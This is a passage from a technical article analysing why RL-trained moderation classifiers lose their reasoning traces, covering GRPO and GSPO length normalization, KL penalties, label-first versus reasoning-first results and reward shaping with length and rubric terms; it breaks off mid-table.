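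He and colleagues started from the same Qwen model, and on their classification task it did best when it gave the class without reasoning first. If that is generally true of classification, the theory predicts that training will not select for longer traces. (Whether moderation is such a task is a separate question.)

The theory also explains how thinking can help at first and then disappear. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal agent never thinks in their model, because it can immediately take any action that thinking would lead to and avoid the discount. They illustrate this with an agent on a line of ten positions whose goal is at one end. The agent walks the wrong way in one internal state and towards the goal in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches to the better state before walking. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal. After ten,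 it walks straight to the goal from every position.

A classifier could go through the same stages. At first, working through the rules might help it find the right label. As training continues on the same few hundred posts, it might learn to predict the label directly from features of a post, and the trace would then add nothing. This explanation fits the Meta run, but it is an inference, because Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much the trace contributed at different stages of training.

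The proof also depends on the discount. A label-only reward usually has none, because a correct label earns 1 however late it comes. Without a discount, unhelpful reasoning doesn't reduce the reward, so length will collapse only if something else puts long traces at a disadvantage.

### Broken formats

The longer the output, the more chances there are for an error. A model may fail to close its reasoning section, or produce a record that the scoring program can't read, and then lose the reward even if its classification was right.

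Suppose each word has a 0.05% chance of leading to such an error. An output of 250 words then has an 88% chance of staying readable ($0.9995^{250}$), and one of 50 words has a 98% chance. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9995 per word. If a model is right 85% of the time after 50 words, it has to be right 94% of the time after 250 words to earn the same average reward. A penalty of this size would hardly matter in the arithmetic test, where the intermediate steps raised one model's accuracy by 91 points, but it would favor shorter outputs in a binary task where reasoning adds two or three points.

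The error rate in this example is invented, and the explanation it illustrates is plausible but untested. Liu and colleagues at Meta found more parsing errors when they sampled at high temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more random, but they don't break these errors down by length. He and colleagues don't report how often long and short outputs broke the format during training either.

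A format reward doesn't necessarily keep the reasoning long. The one He and colleagues used checks that the reasoning and answer sections exist and are in the right order, so a three-word reasoning section earns the full point.

### Training without a KL penalty

Meta's runs had no KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. A model that goes from writing 250 words to writing 50 has moved far from the reference model, so a penalty could have slowed the drop in length.

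But removing the penalty can't explain why the reasoning gets shorter. Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, and its answers to mathematics problems got longer. They argue that the penalty mainly makes sense with a learned reward model, which may become unreliable when outputs differ too much from those it was trained on. When a fixed program checks the answers, there is less reason for the penalty.

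A KL penalty can even make traces shorter if it is summed over tokens. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so the total grows with length. With an average penalty of 0.0004 per token, a 50-token output would lose 0.02 and a 250-token output 0.10. To compensate, the paper adds a reward for longer responses, which consistently produced more detailed reasoning. Without this reward, training worked in some settings and failed in others. The original GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of each rollout, so the penalty doesn't accumulate with length.

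The paper's main text doesn't compare trace lengths in two runs that differ only in the KL coefficient, so it doesn't show how much the missing KL penalty contributed to the shorter traces at Meta.

### Dividing each rollout's update by its length

The optimizer can also favour certain lengths. In GRPO's original loss, each rollout's contribution is an average over its tokens. Leaving clipping aside, every token in rollout $i$ gets the weight

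$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|},$$

where $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens.

When six of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Dividing the advantage by the rollout's length gives each token a weight of about +0.0115 in a correct rollout of 50 tokens and +0.0023 in one of 250. In wrong rollouts of the same lengths, the weights are −0.035 and −0.007. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that this division favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

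These two effects pull in opposite directions, so the overall change in length depends on their sum. The table uses an example with four rollouts of 50 tokens and four of 250, where six of the eight are correct. It compares dividing by each rollout's own length, as GRPO does, with dividing every rollout by the same constant, here the average length of 150.

| Correct rollouts | Length | Sum of advantages | Divided by own length | Divided by 150 |
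|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three short, three long | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four short, two long | 50 | +2.31 | +0.046 | +0.015 |
| | 250 | −2.31 | −0.009 | −0.015 |

If three rollouts of each length are correct, the advantages within each length sum to zero ($3 \times 0.58 - 1.73$, up to rounding). Dividing by 50 or 250 leaves these sums at zero, so the division doesn't push the model towards either length.

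The update favours short answers under both versions if all four short rollouts and only two long ones are correct. If a single token decides whether the model stops at 50 tokens or continues to 250, and both choices are equally likely, the push towards stopping is half the difference between the values for the two lengths. The push is 0.028 with GRPO's division and 0.015 with the constant, so dividing by each rollout's own length makes it 1.8 times as strong.

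If instead all four long rollouts and two short ones are correct, GRPO's division makes the push towards longer reasoning 1.8 times as strong. In this example, the division amplifies an existing connection between length and correctness. It could therefore make reasoning shrink faster in tasks where reasoning adds errors and grow faster in tasks where it helps.

An initial balance may not last, though. The label is also a token, and in a short rollout it gets five times the weight that it gets in a long one. The model may therefore learn to label correctly after short traces sooner than after long ones. Short rollouts would then be correct more often, and the update would begin to favour them. This follows from the formula only if the model learns the two cases more or less separately, and none of the studies discussed here tests it.

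### What experiments show about the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this effect with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of by each rollout's length and does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their run on competition problems, responses at first grew longer with both methods. With GRPO they kept growing even after the reward had begun to level off, while with Dr. GRPO their growth slowed. Wrong answers on the test problems were also considerably shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

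This is good evidence that GRPO's normalization lengthens wrong answers in mathematics, although the experiment changed both divisions at once. It also shows that traces can grow for reasons other than better reasoning, as Liu, Chen and colleagues stress in their account of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The experiment doesn't show that the normalization shortens traces in classification.

The sign of the advantage also affected output length in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), where a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly argues that in GRPO, correct samples alone favour shorter responses and incorrect samples alone favour longer ones. A classifier that is already right most of the time produces mostly correct samples, but its traces need not shrink, because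 GRPO gives the rarer wrong rollouts larger advantages. In the balanced example, these larger advantages exactly offset the smaller number of wrong rollouts.

The division by length also appears in code for GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second model to estimate how good each partial output is. PPO's formula contains no such division, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the text always fills a window of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless. The five include TRL and verl, the two software frameworks that Meta tried, and OpenRLHF, which He and colleagues used. The division may therefore have contributed to the shrinkage that He and colleagues saw, even though they didn't use GRPO.

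*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses PPO with this averaging. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how much credit for the final reward reaches earlier tokens. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the credit fades with distance from the end. The paper shows that averaging over the whole response then favours short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative.

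A simplified calculation shows why. It sets $\lambda$ to 0.95, a value that *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* uses, and ignores the second model's estimates. With a reward of 1, the last token gets a credit of 1, the one before it 0.95, the one before that about 0.90, and so on. The average credit per token is 0.37 in a response of 50 tokens and 0.08 in one of 250. With a reward of −1, the averages are −0.37 and −0.08, so the longer response is penalized less per token.

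On this account, a model that fails at most of its problems and receives negative rewards would write longer and longer responses, while a model that mostly succeeds would write shorter ones. That matches the contrast between hard mathematics and easy classification. The paper's experiment supports the account less strongly than its analysis does. In a PPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss fell as responses got longer, which the paper presents as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. But a correlation within one run can't establish which drives the other.

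### GSPO and clipping whole rollouts

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that treats each rollout as a unit. GRPO multiplies the advantage by a separate probability ratio for every token, while GSPO uses one ratio for the whole rollout:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability of the complete output $o_i$ for input $q$ under the current model, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced it. The exponent turns the ratio into the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token has become 1% more probable, the ratio without the exponent is 1.6 for 50 tokens and 12 for 250. With the exponent, it is 1.01 for both.

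*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the exponent because, without it, changes in a few tokens could make the ratio swing wildly, and outputs of different lengths would need different clipping limits. The exponent improves stability, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the new ratio no longer exactly corrects for the difference between the two models.

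GSPO treats each rollout as a unit but still divides by its length, as GRPO does. *HISPO* (2026) writes out GSPO's gradient, the direction in which training changes the model, and shows that each token's weight contains the factor $1/|o_i|$. Before the first update on a batch, when all ratios equal 1, each token has the same weight under GSPO as under GRPO.

GRPO and GSPO differ once the model starts to change, because GSPO clips whole rollouts. Liu, Yin and colleagues compared them on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the loss function. Response length grew with GRPO and collapsed with GSPO.

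The proposed explanation is that clipping removes more wrong rollouts than correct ones from the update. A correct rollout stops contributing when its ratio rises above the upper limit, and a wrong one stops when its ratio falls below the lower limit. The limits are 1.0025 and 0.998, so a wrong rollout's ratio can move less far from 1 before the rollout drops out. The correct rollouts, which favour shorter reasoning, therefore dominate the update.

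The balanced example shows how this could produce a collapse. With three correct rollouts and one wrong one at each length, the push towards either length was zero. If clipping removes both wrong rollouts, the remaining advantages add up to +1.73 at each length. Dividing by length gives +0.035 per token for the short rollouts and +0.007 for the long ones, so the push towards stopping early is 0.014. Dividing by a constant instead keeps the push at zero. In this example, dividing by length favours short answers even though both lengths are equally accurate.

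Liu, Yin and colleagues remove the division by multiplying each rollout's loss by its length. This kept response length stable on the same model. It also made responses longer on text-only mathematics, where GSPO had not caused a collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,940 tokens there instead of 2,611. These comparisons make the loss function the best-supported cause of length collapse, at least with GSPO. But GSPO lengthened responses once the training data included harder mathematics, so the loss function alone doesn't determine whether responses get shorter or longer.

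### Meta's "sequence-level normalization"

Liu and colleagues at Meta refer to GSPO and write that they normalise rewards over whole outputs to reduce length-dependent bias in the updates. It is hard to tell from this what their training code did, because GSPO normalises rewards in the same way as GRPO and only changes the probability ratio and the clipping.

The loss they print differs from both algorithms. It contains the ratio for the whole output without GSPO's exponent, and it doesn't divide by length. Taken literally, it would give every token in a rollout the full advantage, which would remove the bias in the worked example. But long outputs would pass the clipping limits much sooner than short ones, which would create a different dependence on length. If the code instead used GSPO's ratio, it would still divide by length, and training would still risk a collapse like the one Liu,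 Yin and colleagues observed.

Liu and colleagues at Meta list the normalization in their general training set-up, which suggests that all their runs used it. But they mention it again right after describing the fall from 250 words to under 50, as if it were a remedy, so it isn't clear whether that run already used it. The main text doesn't compare trace lengths with and without the normalization, so it could have slowed the fall, contributed to it or had little effect.

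## Whether classification needs the reasoning that is lost

Liu and colleagues at Meta treat length collapse as a problem to fix, and they got better results after adding a reward for length. A paper by He and colleagues treats it as efficient and concludes that their model had learned that naming the class was enough. Which view is right depends on how accurate the classifier is with and without reasoning, and on what else people want the reasoning trace for.

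### Training without a reasoning step

He and colleagues tested their method, GenCLS++, on seven datasets. Four are public and cover emotions, types of edit, app descriptions and news headlines. The other three are private and cover search queries. The method starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning in which the model outputs only a class and gets a reward of 1 if that class exactly matches the label.

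Accuracy was on average 3.46% higher, in relative terms, than after plain SFT. This figure includes the benefit of picking the best of many combinations of training and test prompts. On the public datasets, reinforcement learning itself added between 0.35 and 1.15 percentage points to the best SFT model. The SFT step mattered far more, since models given SFT before reinforcement learning were on average 18% more accurate, also in relative terms, than models that started reinforcement learning from the original model.

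The comparison with reasoning covers only the edit dataset. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote traces for the training examples, and He and colleagues counted a trace as valid only if R1 gave the right class in all three attempts. The table gives accuracy after reinforcement learning for each of three starting models.

| Starting model | Label first | Short reasons first | Long thinking first |
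|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3% | 62.3% | 46.6% |
| After SFT with short reasons | 77.1% | 79.5% | 78.6% |
| After SFT on labels only | 85.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The best score came from giving the label first, but the lead over giving short reasons first was 0.22 points, or five of the 2,312 test items. In the other two rows, short reasons did better. The starting model made a much larger difference. With short reasons first, the model that began with label-only SFT beat the one that began with reasoned SFT by six points, probably because the filter on R1's traces left the second model with fewer hard examples to learn from. He et al. also describe the three orders as inference strategies, so each row may show one trained model prompted in three ways. The result is good evidence that this task doesn't need long reasoning, but it only weakly supports the claim that reasoning hurts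 performance.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison on images in *To Think or Not To Think*. They used GRPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 11 image-classification datasets, with four labelled images per class and no SFT beforehand. In the first method (called CLS-RL in an earlier version of the paper), the model had to reason before answering and earned one point for the format and one for the class. In the second (No-Thinking-RL), the prompt asked for the answer directly, and the model earned a point only if its output matched the class name exactly, so it earned nothing if it added any reasoning.

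Training without reasoning gave an average accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 81.3% with reasoning and 70.7% for SFT. It was more accurate on nine datasets, tied on one and less accurate on one. Two of the datasets, car models and satellite images, account for 60% of the total difference. Training without reasoning was also much faster, taking 94 minutes on ImageNet compared with 1,587 with reasoning.

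The advantage did not hold for every task and model size:

| Task | Model size | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four datasets | 7B | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Spatial questions | 2B | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| Spatial questions | 7B | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 2B | 52.5% | 70.9% |
| Visual puzzles | 7B | 66.6% | 80.7% |
| Mathematics with images | 2B | 44.9% | 48.8% |
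| Mathematics with images | 7B | 64.6% | 59.1% |

Mathematics is the only task here where reasoning helped, and only the larger model benefited. Li and colleagues found that most of the 2-billion-parameter model's reasoning was trivial and contributed nothing to the answer. So whether reasoning helps depends on the model as well as the task, and a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

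Some of the harm seems to come from training. When Li and colleagues gave the reasoning-trained models an empty reasoning section at test time, accuracy rose on the spatial questions and puzzles but stayed well below that of the models trained without reasoning. They also trained models to answer first and explain afterwards. On the tasks where reasoning had hurt, these models learned faster and scored higher than those that reasoned first, which supports the idea that text before the answer makes the reward harder to learn from.

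However, neither study tests a model whose reasoning traces stayed long and sound, which is what Meta's developers wanted. Li and colleagues saw response length drop sharply during classification training, at the same steps where the accuracy reward jumped. Like He and colleagues, they therefore compared a model that never reasoned with one that had lost much of its reasoning by the end of training.

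### Letting the model decide when to reason

If the efficient reading is right, a model that is free to skip reasoning should skip it only where it doesn't help. Li and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to judge first whether a problem needed reasoning. Early in training, the model reasoned on some problems and not others, but it later settled on always or never reasoning for a whole task. On mathematics, the 2-billion-parameter model stopped reasoning and the 7-billion-parameter model always reasoned, which was the better option for each. Accuracy was about equal to, or higher than, that of the better fixed method (always reasoning or never reasoning). But because the model settled on one option per task, a classifier trained this way might stop reasoning on the few hard posts because most posts are easy.

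Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not?*, aimed to have the model choose whether to think on each question. Their method, TON, has two stages. In the SFT stage, the base model sees questions with their answers and writes a thought linking each question to its answer. A program then replaces half of these thoughts with an empty one, so the model learns that it can answer with or without a thought. The second stage is GRPO with rewards for the answer and the format, and no penalty for length.

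Outputs became much shorter, and the share of skipped thoughts rose during training:

| Task | Model size | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, TON | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, TON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 3B | 93.5% | 98.5% | 227 | 28 |
| Geometry | 3B | 37% | 51% | 272 | 96 |
| Geometry | 7B | 44% | 61% | 1,069 | 112 |
| Phone navigation | 3B | 59% | 59% | 3,664 | 922 |

The savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. On counting and geometry, plain GRPO started without an SFT stage, so TON's higher accuracy may come from the extra training and have nothing to do with skipping. On phone navigation with the 3-billion model, both methods had an SFT stage, and accuracy was equal at a quarter of the length. (With a 7-billion model, TON scored 45% there and GRPO 23%, but a baseline that does far worse at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion is hard to trust.)

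Wang, Lin and colleagues also compared navigation models fine-tuned with and without thoughts. They found that 52.1% of answers were right with or without thoughts, and 14.5% were right only without them. The model with thoughts was more accurate overall, so some answers depended on them. None of these tasks is moderation, but a moderation queue plausibly has a similar mix of cases.

TON needed its SFT stage because prompting alone didn't work. When Wang, Lin and colleagues used a prompt that allowed the model to skip reasoning on easy questions, it did so in only two of the geometry outputs and in none of the navigation outputs. GRPO can reinforce an empty trace only if the model sometimes produces one. At Meta, the traces shortened gradually without such a stage, presumably because ordinary sampling already produced some shorter ones.

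Reinforcement learning can also bring reasoning back. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports on three models trained with their thinking mode switched off. After training, a judge model rated the 8-billion-parameter model's responses as more like thinking than the original non-thinking responses in 94% of comparisons. This is consistent with Hanna and Corrado's theory that training favours thinking where it raises the reward.

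### Label first or reasoning first in a guard model

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba ran the test closest to moderation. Their paper, *YuFeng-XGuard*, describes a guard model with 8 billion parameters that first names a risk category, or "safe", and then explains its choice. They trained one version with SFT on 2 million examples and another with GRPO added. The GRPO reward gave 0.5 for the right safe-or-unsafe judgment and 0.5 for the right category, and subtracted 0.2 for a broken format. They tested both versions with the label first and with the explanation first. The figures are F1 scores.

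| Test group | SFT, label first | SFT, reasoning first | GRPO, label first | GRPO, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.54 | 78.39 | 79.75 | 79.84 |
| Responses | 80.63 | 78.34 | 80.58 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 | 74.19 | 76.46 | 79.34 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.51 | 76.42 | 78.21 | 78.55 |
| Attack prompts | 93.66 | 92.47 | 93.79 | 94.09 |
| Attack responses | 83.79 | 82.10 | 83.86 | 83.55 |
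| Safe-completion prompts | 89.32 | 88.58 | 89.91 | 90.53 |
| Safe-completion responses | 53.87 | 53.17 | 54.93 | 54.76 |
| Unweighted average | 79.32 | 77.96 | 79.69 | 80.19 |

Before GRPO, reasoning first scored lower than giving the label first in all eight groups, by 1.4 points on average. After GRPO, it scored higher in six of them, and its average lead across all eight was 0.5 points. GRPO added 2.2 points to the reasoning-first scores and 0.4 to the label-first scores. So reinforcement learning made the reasoning more useful even with a reward that checks only labels and format, contrary to what one might expect from Meta's results.

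Most of the benefit of reasoning first comes from multilingual prompts, which supply 71% of its final lead. Without them, the lead falls to 0.2 points. Perhaps the model gains from restating foreign text before judging it. Some of the improvement may also come from practice with the new order, since SFT had trained the model to put the label first. The ablation doesn't include trace lengths, so it is unclear whether the explanations got shorter under GRPO.

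Lin and colleagues released the SFT model. Their product screens traffic in real time, so it had to give its decision in the first token, and in that mode they judged the gains from GRPO marginal or inconsistent. Reasoning first would have slowed every decision, and leaving GRPO out kept the system simpler. A team that reviews a small number of difficult accounts could look at the same table and choose GRPO with reasoning instead.

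### Rules with conditions and exceptions

Most of the tasks above have fixed classes that the model can learn from examples, but moderation rules often have several conditions. Suppose a marketplace bans knife sales, exempts kitchen knives, and withdraws the exemption if the seller offers to skip the age check. For a post selling a chef's knife, the model has to establish what kind of knife it is and whether the seller offers to skip the age check, then combine the two facts. If it writes a reasoning trace, it can record each finding and use it in the next step, instead of having to do everything in the computation that produces a single token.

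A classifier may be able to apply rules it has seen in training without reasoning through them. If most training posts about chef's knives were allowed, "chef's knife" is a good predictor of "harmless". But if the marketplace later removes the exemption for chef's knives, a model that relies on this association will keep letting the posts through, whereas a model that works through the written rules has to change only one step.

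Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, measured both situations. They trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model by SFT on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and another on labels alone. A third learned from traces that R1 had cut to one sentence, about 15 tokens instead of 300. They tested all three on standard safety benchmarks and on two benchmarks with custom rules. One of the two, CoSA, includes rules that contradict the usual ones, such as rules permitting slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting.

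| Training | Standard safety, F1 | Custom rules, F1 | CoSA alone, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.818 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.837 |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.882 |

On the standard benchmarks, one-sentence reasoning traces worked as well as fifteen-sentence ones. On CoSA, full traces raised the score by 0.064 and one-sentence traces raised it by 0.019, so shortening removed about 70% of the gain. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training set, the CoSA score was again lower with one-sentence traces than with full ones (0.810 versus 0.848). R1 shortened the traces in these experiments. A model that shortens its own traces under reinforcement learning might keep the parts that matter for new rules, but the reward doesn't favor keeping them, because the rules don't change during training.

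A classifier can also learn to cope with changed rules by training on varied ones. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier that gives its label before any written reasoning, using examples for which another model had invented new rules. The same post could be safe under one set of rules and a violation under another, so the classifier couldn't get the label from the post alone. They tested it on a marketplace benchmark with added rules and on another that widened or narrowed existing categories.

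| Model | Added rules, F1 | Widened or narrowed rules, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, label first | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Thinking made a large difference for the general-purpose Qwen3 models, especially the smaller one, but the specialised model did about as well without it. Alibaba built both benchmarks, and they test the same kinds of rule change that it used in training, so a model that reasons might still do better on new kinds. Even so, a team that expects its rules to change can either keep the reasoning traces or train on many versions of the rules.

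### Three reasons for keeping a trace

Papers tend to give several arguments for explicit reasoning at once. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on visual puzzles, mentions generalisation, safety and transparency in one sentence. In a moderation classifier, a reasoning trace can improve accuracy under the current rules, explain a decision to a reviewer or user, and help the classifier adapt when the rules change. Shortening the trace affects each of these uses differently.

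Losing reasoning does the least harm to accuracy under fixed rules. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning made safety classifiers more accurate, but Sreedhar and colleagues got the whole gain on standard benchmarks with one sentence of reasoning. Training on traces can also help a model that doesn't write its reasoning when classifying. Sreedhar and colleagues trained another model with traces for half of the examples and only labels for the other half. It scored 0.846 on the standard benchmarks when it wrote its reasoning and 0.847 when it didn't, while a model trained only on labels scored 0.832.

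When reasoning is used to explain a decision, its content matters more than its length. A user can learn from one sentence which rule a post broke and which words broke it. If the trace is empty, an explanation written after the label, as in Alibaba's model, can replace it without slowing classification, because the system acts on the label and produces the explanation only on request. A reviewer can check this justification against the post, but it doesn't show how the model reached its decision.

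Reasoning written before the label isn't always a better record. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the answer implied by each trace and compared it with the final answer. The two sometimes differed, more often on puzzles than in classification. When they differed, the final answer was right much more often than the trace's, so a reader who trusted the trace would have been misled.

Short reasoning traces harm a classifier most when it has to adapt to new rules, at least if it was trained on one set of rules. Tests under the old rules would not detect this loss.

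### A comparison that could settle the dispute

One moderation task would be enough if the experiment kept apart the things that these studies vary together. From the same starting model, with the same labelled posts, developers would train three classifiers by reinforcement learning:

- one that outputs only the label;
- one that reasons first, with nothing to stop its traces from shrinking;
- one that reasons first, with a reward that holds the traces near their original length.

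They would run the whole set twice, once after SFT on labels and once after SFT on traces, because the starting model affected He and colleagues' results so much. Reasoning rollouts take far longer to generate, so a fair comparison would report results at equal training compute as well as after equal numbers of steps. The tests would include posts under the training rules and under altered rules that reverse many of the labels.

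The test set has to be large. With 2,312 items and an accuracy near 85%, the standard error of the difference between two classifiers is about one percentage point if their errors are independent. Halving that error takes about 10,000 items. Classifiers that share most of their mistakes need fewer items, but they would still have to be trained several times, because results can vary between runs by more than the effect being measured.

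If the classifier with long traces is the most accurate under the training rules, the collapse has reduced accuracy and Meta's developers are right to repair it. Testing the same classifier with an empty trace would show whether the gain comes from writing the reasoning or from having trained with it. If the long-trace classifier is the most accurate only under altered rules, the collapse is harmless until the rules change. If the label-only classifier is just as accurate in both tests, the developers can drop the reasoning step and generate explanations only on request.

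## Adding rewards for format, length and quality of reasoning

A reward that keeps reasoning traces near their original length is one way to stop them from shrinking. Liu and colleagues at Meta wanted their classifiers' reasoning to be longer and based on the post and the rules, so they added several terms to the reward for the right label. This practice is called reward shaping.

### Meta's four-part reward

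The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_2 \cdot \text{format} + w_3 \cdot \text{length} + w_4 \cdot \text{rubric}$$

The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ add up to 1, and Liu and colleagues set each of them to one quarter.

| Term | What it checks | What scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The final label matches the reference label | A program |
| Format | The trace and the answer have the required structure | A program |
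| Length | The output falls within a desired range | A program |
| Rubric | The trace follows the instructions and applies the rules and criteria correctly | A language model acting as judge, or human annotations |

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. For example, when the task is to compare two profiles, the judge checks whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly. The judge's answers are combined into a single number for the whole output. The paper doesn't give the desired length range or the formula for the length term.

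The extra terms also change which groups of rollouts GRPO can learn from. Eight correct rollouts for the same post produce no update under a label-only reward, but under Meta's reward they can still score differently on length and the rubric. If four have a full, well-rated trace and four have only the label, the first four get a reward of 1.0 and an advantage of +1, and the other four get a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of −1.

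Lowering the weights of the length and rubric terms to 0.05 each would hardly matter in such a group. The rewards would be 1.0 and 0.9, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would still be +1 and −1. The weights matter only in groups where the labels also differ.

### When good reasoning outweighs a wrong label

Suppose one rollout gives the correct label in the right format but no reasoning. It earns the full accuracy and format rewards and nothing for length or rubric, for a total of 0.5. Another rollout gives the wrong label, but its reasoning trace has the desired length and the judge rates it highly. It misses only the accuracy reward and earns 0.75.

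If a group contains four rollouts with bare correct labels and four with well-argued wrong ones, the correct rollouts get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1, so training makes the wrong label more likely on this post. A label-only reward would reverse the signs.

The conflict is milder when the group also contains rollouts that get everything right, because they earn 1.0. In a group with two of those, three bare correct labels and three well-argued wrong ones, the advantages are +1.44, −1.12 and +0.16 respectively. Training then mostly reinforces the complete answers, but it still slightly reinforces the well-argued wrong labels and discourages the bare correct ones.

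Even a good judge gives limited help. A wrong label usually comes from a mistake in the reasoning, such as a misread condition, and a judge that checks the trace against the post might catch it. But if the trace fails one of three rubric criteria, the wrong rollout still gets a reward of about 0.67. A rubric score of zero lowers that to 0.5, the same reward as a correct label with no reasoning. The judge can then make the correct label score higher only by giving it some credit despite the missing reasoning.

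Changing the weights works better. The two rollouts have the same format score, so the correct label wins whenever

$$w_1 > w_3 + w_4,$$

that is, whenever accuracy weighs more than length and rubric together.

If the other three weights are equal, the accuracy weight must be above 0.4 for a bare correct label to receive a higher reward than a well-argued wrong one. At an accuracy weight of 0.5, the correct label receives 0.67 and the wrong one 0.5.

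Adjusting the weights doesn't help when every rollout has the wrong label, because the accuracy term is then the same for all of them and GRPO reinforces whichever wrong answer is best argued. To prevent this, developers can make the quality rewards conditional on a correct label, often called gating. If only correct rollouts can earn the length and rubric terms, Meta's equal weights give the bare correct label 0.5, the well-argued wrong one 0.25 and a complete answer 1.0.

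*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses gating to train search agents, which look up information and cite it. Only rollouts with a correct final answer receive the rubric reward. In a comparison run, all rollouts could receive it, and some incorrect ones got positive advantages when their group contained few correct answers, which often happened early in training. The paper also tested rubric reward weights between 0 and 0.5 and found that a moderate value worked best.

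Reference labels in content moderation can be wrong. If a reviewer mislabelled a post, a trace that analyses it correctly earns no quality reward under gating. Gating also doesn't stop a correct label with a false but convincing explanation from earning the full reward if the judge misses the error.

### What the extra rewards changed at Meta

Liu and colleagues tested the rewards on Task1 with two models, adding first the length term and then the rubric term. The table gives their results, with intervals in brackets.

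| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| | With length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| | With length and rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| | With length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| | With length and rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

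The length term raised F1 by seven points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but did not raise it on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recall rose while precision hardly changed, which means the model flagged about 40% more posts. The rubric term raised precision on both models, by 13 points on Qwen3-8B and 9 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and also raised recall.

All the F1 intervals for a given model overlap, so the size of the gains is uncertain, though the differences could still be real. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, adding both terms improved F1 by about 1.8 standard errors on Qwen3-8B and 2.0 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The seven-point gain from the length term is about 1.1 standard errors. Comparing the classifiers post by post could be more precise, since they probably share many of their mistakes. But a second training run might give different scores, and the intervals may not account for that.

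The evidence for the rubric is therefore suggestive, and stronger than the evidence for the length term. But none of the Task1 runs used the rubric without the length term, so the rubric may only work when something else keeps the traces long enough to judge, or the length term may be unnecessary once there is a rubric.

Qwen3-8B reaches an F1 of 0.87 on Task1 elsewhere in the paper, so the reward ablation must have used a weaker training set-up or a different test. The rubric might add less to a classifier that already scores this well.

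On Task3, Liu and colleagues found that PRAUC was 4% higher with the rubric reward than with the baseline of accuracy and format rewards. They apparently mean four percentage points, and they give no uncertainty interval. On this task, human annotations could verify the rubric labels. If annotators have recorded whether each condition of a rule applies to a post, training can reward the model for getting those conditions right without rewarding a persuasive style. Such annotations take expert time, which Meta's team was short of.

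### A target length that padding can't reach

A length reward encourages padding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues addressed this in ConsistentGuard, a guard model described in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025). They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,000 training examples. They ran SFT on reasoning traces from a larger model, then GRPO with rewards for accuracy, format, length and diversity of wording.

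The length reward follows a sine curve:

$$r_{\text{len}} = \sin\left(\frac{\pi L}{2L_{\text{best}}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the length of the reasoning and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the target. With a target of 200 tokens, the rewards are:

| Length in tokens | Calculation | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
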